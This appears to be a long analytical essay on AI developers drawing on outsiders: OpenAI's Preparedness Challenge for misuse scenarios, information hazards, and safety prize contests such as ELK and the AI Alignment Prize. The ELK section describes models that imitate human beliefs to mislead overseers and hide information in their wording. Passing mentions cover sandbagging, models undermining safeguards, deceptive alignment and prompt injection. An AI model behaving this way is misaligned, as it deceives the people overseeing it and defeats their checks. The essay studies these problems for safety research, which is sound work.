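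| Probing weak points in biological or chemical safeguards | Staff and vetted testers | Everyone who reads the detailed question learns something dangerous | Staff can split off a harmless part that is still useful |
| Improving scores on a well-measured failure | Automated researchers under staff supervision | They can make many cheap attempts and learn from each | The benchmark stops reflecting how the model really behaves |
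| Solving a narrow problem that has defeated the staff | Open call with a prize | Outsiders solved 49 of 166 such problems on InnoCentive | Solvers would need equipment or models they don't have |
| Borrowing a method from another profession | Specialists approached directly, or an open call if the right field is unknown | Most InnoCentive winners reused existing solutions | The developer needs the expertise often enough to hire for it |
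| Finding dangers missing from the staff's list | People from many professions, asked for general descriptions | Outsiders may know systems that the staff have never worked with | Entries mostly repeat the list, or invite dangerous detail |
| Conceptual or theoretical research with no agreed test | Independent researchers on grants or fellowships | By OpenAI's account, labs hold no comparative advantage here | The research comes to depend on the newest models |
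| Designing new tests and checking automated research | Outside researchers alongside staff | Agents can't improve what nobody measures, and staff may share their blind spots | The outsiders turn out to share those blind spots too |

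## Asking the public for misuse scenarios

In 2023 OpenAI asked the public for help finding dangers missing from its own list. It opened the Preparedness Challenge on 26 October, the day it announced its Preparedness team, and took entries until 31 December. The $25,000 prizes in API credits were also meant to help it find new staff.

On the entry form for its *Preparedness Challenge*, OpenAI told people to imagine that they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to Whisper, which transcribes speech; Voice, which turns text into speech; GPT-4V, which can interpret images; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures. Entrants had to think of the "most unique, while still being probable" misuse that could be catastrophic. In OpenAI's example, someone uses the models to trick infrastructure workers into installing malware that shuts down a power grid.

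Unrestricted access is roughly what someone would have after stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). At the launch, OpenAI had listed several questions it needed to answer, including what malicious actors might do with stolen weights.

Entrants wrote one answer of up to 20 words and another of up to 100, and linked to a PDF of no more than three pages. OpenAI then asked them to imagine they had joined the Preparedness team and to write two more answers of up to 450 words in total.

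Some people misunderstood the request. MSPoweruser's *With OpenAI Preparedness Challenge, you can win API credits worth $25,000* told readers to send in research projects, tools or other resources for preventing misuse, but the entry form first asked people to describe an attack. OpenAI is probably partly to blame, because it had described the contest as being "for catastrophic misuse prevention", and someone who saw only that phrase would reasonably have prepared a defence.

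### What came back

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Its staff graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The criteria didn't include likelihood, although the question had asked for a probable misuse. OpenAI did say the best entries included proofs of concept and explained what AI added compared with doing the same thing without it.

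The company announced ten winners but listed only nine titles. Two concerned health care: keeping people from getting treatment and interfering with a patient's doses. Three concerned information: finding private facts that people discuss or release in public settings, reverse-engineering classified material, and choosing targets for blackmail and scams. The others were a financial crisis in a strategically important country, plane crashes caused through radio frequencies, large-scale ransomware, and prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a model reads).

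Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, and wrote about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. Yet none of the nine titles mentions political persuasion. The grading may explain this, since such a common idea can't score well for uniqueness. A developer that read only the winning entries would have missed the most common worry.

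### How much the 70% is worth

The figure could be a real warning. The entries came in several languages, so the entrants didn't all follow the same newspapers. Anyone who has lived through a disinformation campaign or lost money to a scammer also knows something about persuasion that an AI engineer may not. There is also some evidence that chatbots can shift firmly held beliefs. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention Cornell and MIT research in which talking with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. That use was benign, but a propagandist would want the same ability.

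The focus on persuasion and deception could also reflect OpenAI's own materials and the news at the time. "Individualized persuasion" came first in OpenAI's published list of dangers. The form gave an example of social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and named models that handle speech and pictures, which suggests faked voices and photographs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats* quotes a launch-day TechCrunch report that began its account of the team's work with AI's ability "to persuade and fool humans". An American presidential election was also a year away.

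OpenAI didn't explain how it counted, either. A scenario like its own power-grid example depends on persuading a few workers, but the harm is a blackout. If the 70% includes entries like that, fewer people were worried about persuasion as a catastrophe in itself.

Correlation between entrants, which makes a pile of ideas less useful, also makes a count of their opinions less reliable. Suppose there were 300 entrants whose mistakes have a correlation of $r$. Their average opinion is then only as reliable as that of

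$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent people. At a correlation of 0.01, the 300 entrants are worth 75 independent people. At 0.05 they are worth about 19, and at 0.25 about four, and in that last case no number of further entries would get the figure above four.

Even a perfectly independent sample would mainly have shown which misuses come to mind when people are asked, not how likely or severe they are. The 70% is therefore good evidence that people worry about persuasion, but rather weak evidence about where the worst harm lies. Discarding it would still be a mistake, because a popular fear can be correct.

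A developer could easily measure how much an example on the entry form influences what people submit. It could show the example to a random half of the entrants and leave it off the form for the rest. If 70% of the people who saw the example wrote about persuasion and only 45% of the others did, the example would have raised the share by about 25 percentage points. With 150 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points. As far as OpenAI has described the challenge, everyone saw the same form.

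### What became of persuasion

On 18 December 2023, 13 days before the challenge closed, OpenAI published the policy it had promised at the launch, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Its four tracked categories include persuasion and closely match the dangers listed at the launch. For each category, OpenAI planned to test its models repeatedly and assign a risk level.

A model rated low for persuasion would be about as convincing as a poor-quality article, and one rated medium would match typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A model rated high would equal a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower once their safeguards were in place, and its first worked example of that rule was a high persuasion score. It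 also outlined some tests, such as whether articles by a model change political beliefs more than articles by people, and whether employees fall for phishing emails written by a model.

The same policy included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophe not yet on the list, and OpenAI later described the challenge as part of this work. For that purpose, the 70% was disappointing, because most entrants named a danger already on the list. When it announced the winners, OpenAI said it was studying how AI affects persuasion and would share more soon.

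Then, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk now has to meet five criteria before OpenAI will track it:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable path by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
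- *Severe*: the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without specifying which ones they fail. A likely candidate is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because political opinion usually shifts over months and other people can argue back. Measurability is another. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released. It would be harder to argue that persuasion isn't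 net new, because OpenAI itself had warned in 2023 that models could make persuasive content nearly free to produce, and a large fall in cost counts as net new.

OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what would replace tracking: the company's published rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Most of these apply to models already in use. The 2025 policy dropped the persuasion score, which could have stopped a release under the 2023 policy if it was bad enough.

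Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it.

The strongest point against OpenAI is probably that it had a middle option. The 2025 framework created "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI committed to developing better tests for them. Persuasion seems to fit that description well, especially if the difficulty was measurement, but OpenAI left it out of those categories too. Part of the subject is still covered by the research category of long-range autonomy, which includes a model carrying out something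 like a cyberattack without human direction, along with any social engineering the attack requires.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, also rejects the removal of persuasion from the framework. It objects more broadly to defending only against moves that somebody can lay out in detail, and this objection applies to calls for scenarios too. If judges reward rigour, clarity and proofs of concept, they will favour dangers that fit neatly into three pages over those that don't, such as a slow change in what a country believes.

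Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published policies in a separate document, announced in May 2026, that explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says it wrote the document because of regulation, so the change is not evidence that the company reconsidered what the entrants told it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. OpenAI's main framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after OpenAI's model Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

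### No record of a hire or a changed test

OpenAI wrote that the challenge "helped us surface new types of risk", so that it could improve its testing and safeguards. In what it has published, OpenAI names no test that changed because of an entry and no entrant whom it hired, so neither purpose of the challenge has a confirmed success. Such cases may exist, since companies seldom explain where a test came from, and a winner could have joined later without an announcement.

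The 2025 framework offers indirect evidence of whether the public revealed a whole new kind of misuse, since it could have added one as a new category. None of the nine published topics became a category. The additions include sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the undermining of safeguards by the model itself. Both concern what a model might do on its own, which entrants acting as human attackers would have had little reason to describe. An entry could still have improved a test within an existing category (the ransomware scenario would belong under cybersecurity, for example), but outsiders couldn't see that kind of change.

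### The danger in the ideas themselves

Asking strangers for attack ideas can cause harm even if the developer handles every entry honestly. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several ways true information can be dangerous. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and so can an idea without details, such as the idea that a nuclear chain reaction might power a bomb. Drawing attention to something can also be dangerous, even if the facts are already public, because a person who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which are any good.

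OpenAI's challenge risked all of these. A PDF with a proof of concept may contain dangerous data, and 20 words can convey a dangerous idea. Publishing a list of winners draws attention to the schemes, out of several hundred, that experts rated highly for technical rigour and potential damage.

The worry about attention has a precedent. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later published in *The Atlantic*, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

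Biologists have had longer than AI developers to think about information hazards. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) discusses several cases in which researchers had to deal with a hazard after it had arisen. In one, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice found that they had made a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. The paper recommends anticipating hazards before the work begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones.

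For an open call, "before the work begins" means before the developer writes the question, because an entrant who plans an attack will still know the plan afterward, however carefully the developer guards its copy.

The usual reply, and a good one, is that defenders need the ideas too. An airline or a hospital can't prepare for a danger that the developer keeps to itself, and serious attackers may have had the idea years ago. Secrecy can also make it harder for other laboratories to check a claim. In 2013, researchers in California announced a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin would work against it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Bostrom argues that a clumsy attempt to hide an idea can also suggest to an adversary that it's worth having.

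Whether it is safe to ask the public for a misuse scenario depends largely on whether defenders or attackers can act on it faster. A bank that learns of a new kind of fraud can often change its checks within weeks, and fraudsters probably know the trick already, so sharing it helps defenders more. Developing a new vaccine takes much longer, and a single attacker could do enormous damage in the meantime. A public call can therefore reasonably ask about fraud but should avoid pathogens. The argument that scenarios help defenders also supports sending each one directly to the people who can use it. A scenario involving aviation, for example, is better sent privately to an aviation regulator than published on a website.

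### Wording the question

The wording comes first among the safeguards because it determines how much danger the later ones have to deal with. Here is a poor question, which resembles OpenAI's in some ways but is worse:

A developer could ask members of the public to put themselves in the place of a malicious actor with unlimited access to its models. Entrants would describe, step by step, the most damaging attack they could carry out and attach a demonstration. The developer would publish the best entries.

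It asks for methods when the developer mostly needs to know about consequences. It also pays people for building something harmful, and promises publication before anyone has read a word. A better question might be this:

> Think of a service you know well from your work, such as a payroll office or a water company. What could go badly wrong for the people who depend on it if someone used a very capable AI model to cause trouble? In up to 150 words, tell us who would suffer and roughly how many, what makes this difficult today (skill, time, money or staff), which of those difficulties AI might remove, and what early sign someone in your job would notice. Please do not explain how to do it, name particular sites or weaknesses, or try it out. Do not send ideas about biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If you work in one of those fields, send only your name and profession,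 and we may contact you. We will not publish your answer.

The question about numbers gives the developer an estimate of severity. The question about today's difficulties helps show whether the danger is net new, and an early sign may lead to something measurable. Together, the answers cover much of what a company like OpenAI would need to know before adding a risk to its list. Asking people about their own work should also produce more varied answers, since a payroll clerk asked about payroll is less likely to repeat what she read about elections.

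This version has drawbacks. Answers without methods are harder to verify, and some will be vague or wrong. The payroll office and water company examples will also influence what people suggest, as OpenAI's power grid example did, so the organiser should rotate the examples at random. For the few answers that look both serious and unfamiliar, staff can later ask each respondent privately for more detail.

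When a call for misuse scenarios is also used to recruit, entrants find it harder to hold back attack detail, because those who hope for a job want to show their technical skill. Organizers should tell entrants clearly that extra detail won't improve their chances.

### Excluding, receiving, screening and publishing

The next step is to exclude the fields in which even a short answer could help someone kill many people. In 2023, OpenAI instead invited misuse scenarios in any category, including the weapons on its own list. It wrote in its 2025 framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is a good reason to leave that subject out of a public form. A developer can put its biological and chemical questions to vetted specialists.

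Excluding people might mean missing a valuable idea from someone unexpected, but the nine published titles suggest that the loss would have been small in 2023.

Entrants also need a private way to submit their ideas. OpenAI asked for a direct link to a PDF, so entrants had to put their documents online themselves, presumably where anyone with the link could open them. An upload form whose submissions only a few named staff could read would have avoided this. The organiser should also set a date for deleting entries it has no use for, because a ranked collection of attack ideas would be well worth stealing. Confidentiality agreements can add some protection, mainly for the few entrants whom staff ask for more detail.

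Someone then has to screen the entries before they reach the judges. The screener should know enough about the dangerous fields to recognise a hazard and have the authority to remove an entry from the general pile and pass it to a specialist. Short answers make screening much faster. If a 150-word answer takes two minutes to check, 300 of them take ten hours, whereas 300 three-page PDFs at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours. The screener also needs contacts outside the company, so that a credible warning about hospitals can go to someone who protects them.

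The last decision is what to publish. OpenAI had promised to publish novel ideas and entries but published only titles. That was safer, but it should have promised less at the start. Even a title can draw attention to a good idea, so a specialist should read each one before publication and replace it with a broader label where necessary. However, nobody outside the company can tell from nine titles whether the winning ideas were any good or whether OpenAI acted on them. Without adding much to the hazard, a developer could also publish how many entries raised each broad subject, how many described something its staff hadn't considered, and how many led to a new test.

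## Offering prizes for solutions

A prize contest pays only for the best entries, so it suits an organiser who doesn't know who can help and doesn't want to pay for failures. Four contests on AI safety between 2017 and 2025 published enough about their results to compare, and charities or volunteers ran all four. The earliest was open to almost any useful idea and lost most of its entrants within a year.

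### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano. They wanted "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment", and they accepted blog posts as well as papers. Slepnev, posting on LessWrong as cousin_it (2018), reported in *Announcement* that the first round drew over 40 entries and paid out $15,000, three times the planned amount. The second round drew 37 entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). That summer, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported only 12 participants in the third round, and the fourth drew 10 entries.

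| Round | Open | Entries | Awards | Paid | Average payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Just over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 | Mid-January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Mid-April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Mid-July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

(LessWrong puts the total at $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

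The organisers thought two and a half months might be too short, so they kept the fourth round open for more than twice that long. Entries therefore fell even more steeply per month than in total, from about 20 a month in the first round to fewer than two in the last.

The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold, partly because similar sums went to fewer people. Entrants couldn't know that average beforehand, but the money organisers promised in advance also rose, from about $125 per entry in the first round to $1,000 in the fourth. One reader argued that better odds should bring people back until the numbers settled, but that didn't happen.

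A standard model of contests suggests why. Suppose $n$ equally able people compete for a prize worth $V$, and each person's chance of winning equals that person's share of everyone's total effort. Each of them then does best by putting in effort worth

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

For a $10,000 prize, expected winnings are about $244 each with 40 entrants and $900 each with ten. Someone who considered entering but didn't guessed that a winning piece would take about a month. Even at $30 an hour, a month's work costs about $4,800, so the odds could improve a lot and it still wouldn't make sense to start serious research for the money. Entering did make sense for people who had already done the research, since it took almost no extra work.

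### Who entered, and who stopped

The organisers thought novelty had brought many people to the first rounds. A new prize probably also attracts work that people have already half-finished, which it can do only once. The organisers also blamed low prestige. One of them wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, but expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

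An entrant offered another explanation, that perhaps 30 newcomers had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. The results make this plausible. Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner wrote or co-wrote the work that won eight of the 17 awards and $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money. Garrabrant and Kosoy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that does alignment research full-time, so a beginner could reasonably conclude that the professionals would win.

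Turner's success is the best argument on the other side. He was a student doing coursework and research on molecule design when he developed his first winning idea in his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week. He won second prize in the third round and a first prize in the fourth. The contest could therefore reward a newcomer, but with one such success among about 99 entries, it was a slow way to find them.

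Several people complained that the prize rewarded work that would have happened anyway. The second round's top award went to a 67-page paper that was already under way before the contest. One reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement couldn't see the point of rewarding such work if the aim was to stimulate new work.

Christiano apparently replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. He also thought that limiting prizes to work that wouldn't have been done without them would backfire, because every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and nobody could check. He was right about the rule, because a judge can't observe what a paper's author would have done without the prize. But his answer doesn't help an organiser who has a limited budget and needs more research done. That organiser can't directly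 select work that only the prize made possible, but can choose a question that few people are already working on.

Two winners said the prize prompted work they might otherwise have delayed or never finished. Garrabrant won the first round with a post on what goes wrong when someone pursues a measurable stand-in for a goal. Below cousin_it's announcement, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have finished the post without the prize, since it had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He also thought that finishing it got him writing in public, which led to his later posts. Kosoy, who won the third round with a research agenda, said that without the prize she would probably have written it later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything that lacked a substantial theorem.

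Both were already alignment researchers, so the prize seems to have paid them mainly to write up ideas they already had. That can be worth paying for, since a developer can't use an idea that an expert elsewhere has never written down. But an organiser should know whether the money is meant for this, for new research or for attracting new researchers.

The organisers stopped after the fourth round because entries kept falling and they had no good ideas for reversing the decline. Comments on the closing announcement persuaded one organiser that a competition was probably the wrong tool for beginners, who need small, gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better.

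### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest with a much narrower question and much more money. The subject was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). For example, a model might guard a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show, and thieves might take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it. The problem is how to train the model to report that the diamond is gone, as it knows, when a person watching the screen would believe the diamond is safe.

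Ordinary training doesn't solve this, because people can only grade answers they can check. On checkable questions, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that imitates human beliefs. ARC worried that imitation would often be simpler for a model to learn.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for partial solutions. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, which are imagined situations in which a proposed training method would still produce a dishonest model. Any proposal earned $5,000 if it survived all of them and ARC would have to invent a new one to break it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

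Some entrants proposed rewarding models whose answers vary with what is really happening, because an honest model's answers change when the diamond disappears, while an imitator's stay the same if the picture does. ARC replied that an imitator could vary its answers at random, choosing any story that fitted the picture. That trick was already on the list, so the best of these proposals received an honourable mention and $1,000.

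Others proposed rewarding the model when its answers helped a second AI system with a task, since random answers would be little help. But the imitator could hide useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants anticipated this and restricted the wording or required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC could break those versions only by assuming that the imitator could hide messages in invented but believable details that the camera footage neither confirmed nor ruled out. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid those entrants full prizes.

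The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its ELK contest and paid out $274,000, divided among 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organization. This is evidence against the forecast that a bigger prize would mostly attract bad entries, although the two contests differed in more than money. ELK entrants had a definite problem and could tell roughly whether their proposals met the standard before submitting them.

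### Why most of the ELK entries were familiar

ARC received some tricks, perspectives and counterexamples that were new to it, but it said the proposals converged more than it had expected, mostly on approaches its staff had also considered. No prize exceeded $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the kind of idea it most wanted.

ARC's own materials probably caused some of the convergence. Entrants had to study a long report on the strategies its researchers had tried, and ARC told them on the contest page which directions looked promising. For example, it said that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough and that it would hold such proposals to a higher standard. The guidance saved people from wasting weeks, but it also steered them toward similar ideas. An organiser who most wants fresh ideas could give half the entrants the problem without the list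 of earlier attempts, and accept that many of them will rediscover old ideas.

Convergence also makes a failed contest weaker evidence that no simple solution exists. Suppose ARC's staff had overlooked a simple solution, and each independent entrant had a 5% chance of spotting it. The chance that 197 independent entries would all miss it is about 1 in 24,000, so their failure would be strong evidence. If the entries overlapped so much that they were worth only seven independent attempts, the chance of missing it would be about 70%, and their failure would be very weak evidence.

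ARC wanted new ideas, but it also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. For the second purpose, a newcomer who spends a month rediscovering ARC's thinking has done well. The results came out too soon to show how many entrants kept working on ELK. An organiser with this aim should write to all entrants a year later, including those who didn't win, to ask whether they are still working on the problem.

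When a reader asked how work on ELK stood after the contest, Mark Xu replied for ARC that it had spent about nine months on the problem and had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He put the chance of a complete solution, one that works even in the worst case, at perhaps one in three, and meant to keep aiming for it. Another reader thought this was a mistake and that insisting on the worst case excluded the most promising approaches. The rules let entrants argue that some of ARC's assumptions were impossible or contradictory. But people who think a sponsor has posed the wrong problem mostly won't enter, so the sponsor can't tell from the entries how many such people there are.

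### Paying for arguments and for benchmarks

A contest can also reward arguments. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for new considerations that might change its views about when very powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000. Judging by their titles, many of the winning essays disputed the view that danger is near. One essay argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the default chance of "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training to hide other aims, below 1%.

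On the same day, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report that nobody had entered in the contest. The report covered a tournament in which people forecast threats to humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. So in the sponsor's own opinion, the most useful answer to its question came from outside the contest, from research that had begun nine months before the contest opened.

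This is a good argument for letting people nominate work by others, or for setting aside money for work that already exists. ARC did the latter on a small scale when it paid $11,000 for four proposals it had received before its contest. Such awards come too late to motivate the work they reward, but they may encourage other people to do similar work. They also take little effort to judge because the sponsor already knows the work is good.

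Arguments are hard to judge consistently. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that the judges didn't accept every conclusion they rewarded. At ARC, the entrant and the judge could both check whether an existing counterexample broke a proposal. An essay about the likelihood of catastrophe has no such test, so an entrant has to guess what will persuade the judges.

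The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran the SafeBench contest for new benchmarks with money from Schmidt Sciences. The contest drew nearly 100 entries. The center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a spring 2025 newsletter issue that also announced the contest results, lists three winners at $50,000 and five at $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come of progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

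Some of the winners bear directly on catastrophic misuse. Cybench gives models 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and BioLP-bench tests whether they can find and correct mistakes in biology lab protocols. Anthropic and the American and British government AI institutes had already used Cybench to evaluate advanced models by the time the contest results came out. The other three contests have no such clear evidence of use. But this early use also suggests that some of the money rewarded work that was already useful before the prize.

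Another reason benchmarks are a good subject for outsiders is that automated researchers like Anthropic's need a score they can try to improve, and a new benchmark gives them one.

| Contest | What entrants sent | Entries | Awards | Paid | Average payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | Any useful idea on alignment | About 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 |
| ELK prize | A training method that survives known objections | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |
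| Worldviews contest | An argument about AI timelines or risk | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| SafeBench | A new benchmark | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |

The payouts don't predict the number of entries. SafeBench paid the most per entry but drew half as many entries as ELK, probably because a benchmark takes a team months to build, while an ELK proposal could be a few pages of reasoning.

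### How many people to let in

Economists used to advise organisers to keep contests small, and some models put the ideal number of competitors at two. With more rivals, each competitor is less likely to win and so tries less hard. But more entrants also make it more likely that somebody has an exceptional idea, the best-of-many effect described in the comparison of staff with outsiders.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects using data on 9,661 contests over 645 problems from TopCoder, a site where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The site often ran several contests on the same problem at once with different numbers of competitors, so the researchers could compare large and small contests while holding the problem constant.

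Adding competitors generally lowered scores, as the economists had predicted, but the top score was affected less than the rest. Small contests found better solutions when a problem belonged to one field with established methods, because competitors' loss of effort mattered more there. Large contests did better on problems that drew on several fields, where nobody could tell beforehand which approach would work and extra rivals discouraged people less.

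Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,796 people in 774 programming contests that assigned competitors at random. Most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The theoretical paper *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers an explanation. A larger contest is likely to have a stronger top rival, so an expert who could have won comfortably has to work harder.

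Alignment problems are highly uncertain and draw on several fields, so these results favour open entry. For a routine task, such as speeding up a filter that already works, a developer would do better to invite a few capable teams. The case for open entry is weaker, though, when entrants try similar approaches, as most ELK entrants did.

ARC also largely avoided this discouragement by promising $5,000 to every proposal that met the standard, however many others did. An extra entrant could still slightly reduce other people's chances, because ARC might respond to one entry by publishing a new counterexample that later entries had to handle. The organiser of such a prize can't predict its total cost, so a developer that copies the rule should announce a ceiling on total payments.

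### Choosing the rules

An organiser with a fixed budget must choose between one large prize and several smaller ones. In theory, several prizes encourage weaker entrants, who have a better chance of winning something, and discourage stronger ones, who lose less by missing the top prize. *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests* (Kireyev, 2015) examined this with data from 181 contests on Tongal, a site where people submit advertising ideas of up to 140 characters. Kireyev modelled who enters and how much effort they make, then simulated different rules. In contests with many submissions, splitting the same money into more prizes made almost no difference.

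The organiser can therefore decide on other grounds. Several prizes are usually better for alignment work, because judges who can't reliably rank the top five entries don't have to pick a single winner. Offering several also gives newcomers a realistic target, which the AI Alignment Prize eventually lacked.

In Kireyev's simulations, raising the total prize money brought better ideas, mainly because the ablest people responded, but not many more entrants. Bayus's early results instead suggested that more money brought more entries without more creativity. Neither researcher ran an experiment, and writing a slogan is very different from months of research. It is sounder to compare the prize with the work a serious entry takes. If an entry takes a month and the prize gives a typical entrant an expected $600, the organiser should expect entries from people who have already done the work.

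Organisers who worry about getting too many submissions may want to limit how many each person can send. Kireyev found that such limits brought in more people but lowered the quality of the best idea, because they restricted the most able entrants. The fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize allowed one entry per person, but turnout still fell. ARC had a better rule. People could send several proposals, but ARC promised only the prize that their best one deserved. This lets able people try more than once without giving anyone a reason to send many variations of the same idea.

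Deadlines help people finish work. Garrabrant's draft had sat unfinished for months until a deadline arrived, and about 85% of the ELK proposals came in during the last month. But deadlines favour ideas that people can finish in time. Commenters on the AI Alignment Prize suggested paying whenever a piece of work met a set standard, and promising to keep the prize going long enough that someone could plan six months of thinking around it. That would suit deep theoretical work better, if the sponsor has judges available all year.

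A compromise is to keep a standing offer and judge entries at fixed dates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did something similar within its short contest. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for the 30 proposals received by mid-January, a month before the final deadline, which let later entrants see that ARC did pay. But ARC acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two batches, and it had no time to correct mistakes. Judges can reduce such inconsistency by rescoring a few early entries, with the old marks hidden, before they start on the late ones.

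All four contests paid cash, while OpenAI paid the winners of its Preparedness Challenge in API credits. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, and someone who builds software on its models may like them as much as cash, but they are worth almost nothing to a retired grid engineer. A contest meant to attract people from unfamiliar professions should therefore pay cash. Credits make more sense as a small upfront allowance for entrants who need to run experiments before they can enter.

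Some entrants care more about a response than about money. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second alignment round, wrote that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. John Maxwell, a winner of the first round, said that comments engaging with his work could be almost more rewarding. One reader put real effort into alignment because the prize led them to think that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Developers can offer more of that prestige than two volunteers could, and a reply from one of their researchers costs far less than a prize.

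Feedback can also improve the entries. Turner won with two pieces in the third round, and the second began with another researcher's criticism of the first. He solved the problem in about five hours and spent about eight more writing it up. ARC invited people to send rough outlines and tried to tell them whether the idea qualified, might qualify with changes, was unlikely to qualify or definitely didn't, or whether ARC couldn't follow it. It also told people to ask "dumb questions" in public, so that everybody could benefit from one answer. A developer short of time should write short replies to outlines rather than long comments on losing entries, because entrants can still change course at the outline stage.

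The sponsor also has to decide whether its own associates may enter. Holden Karnofsky's ELK proposals would have earned $15,000, but the Alignment Research Center ruled him ineligible because he sat on its board, and it published both facts. This rule is easy to apply to staff and directors but harder to apply to former colleagues, grantees and friends, because in a small field the judges will know many of the best entrants. Judging without names helps, and sponsors on Tongal work that way, but it's impossible when entrants have to post their work publicly, as they did for the AI Alignment Prize. In that case the organiser can ask each judge to declare connections before reading and to sit out the decisions those connections affect.

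## Paying outsiders to test safeguards

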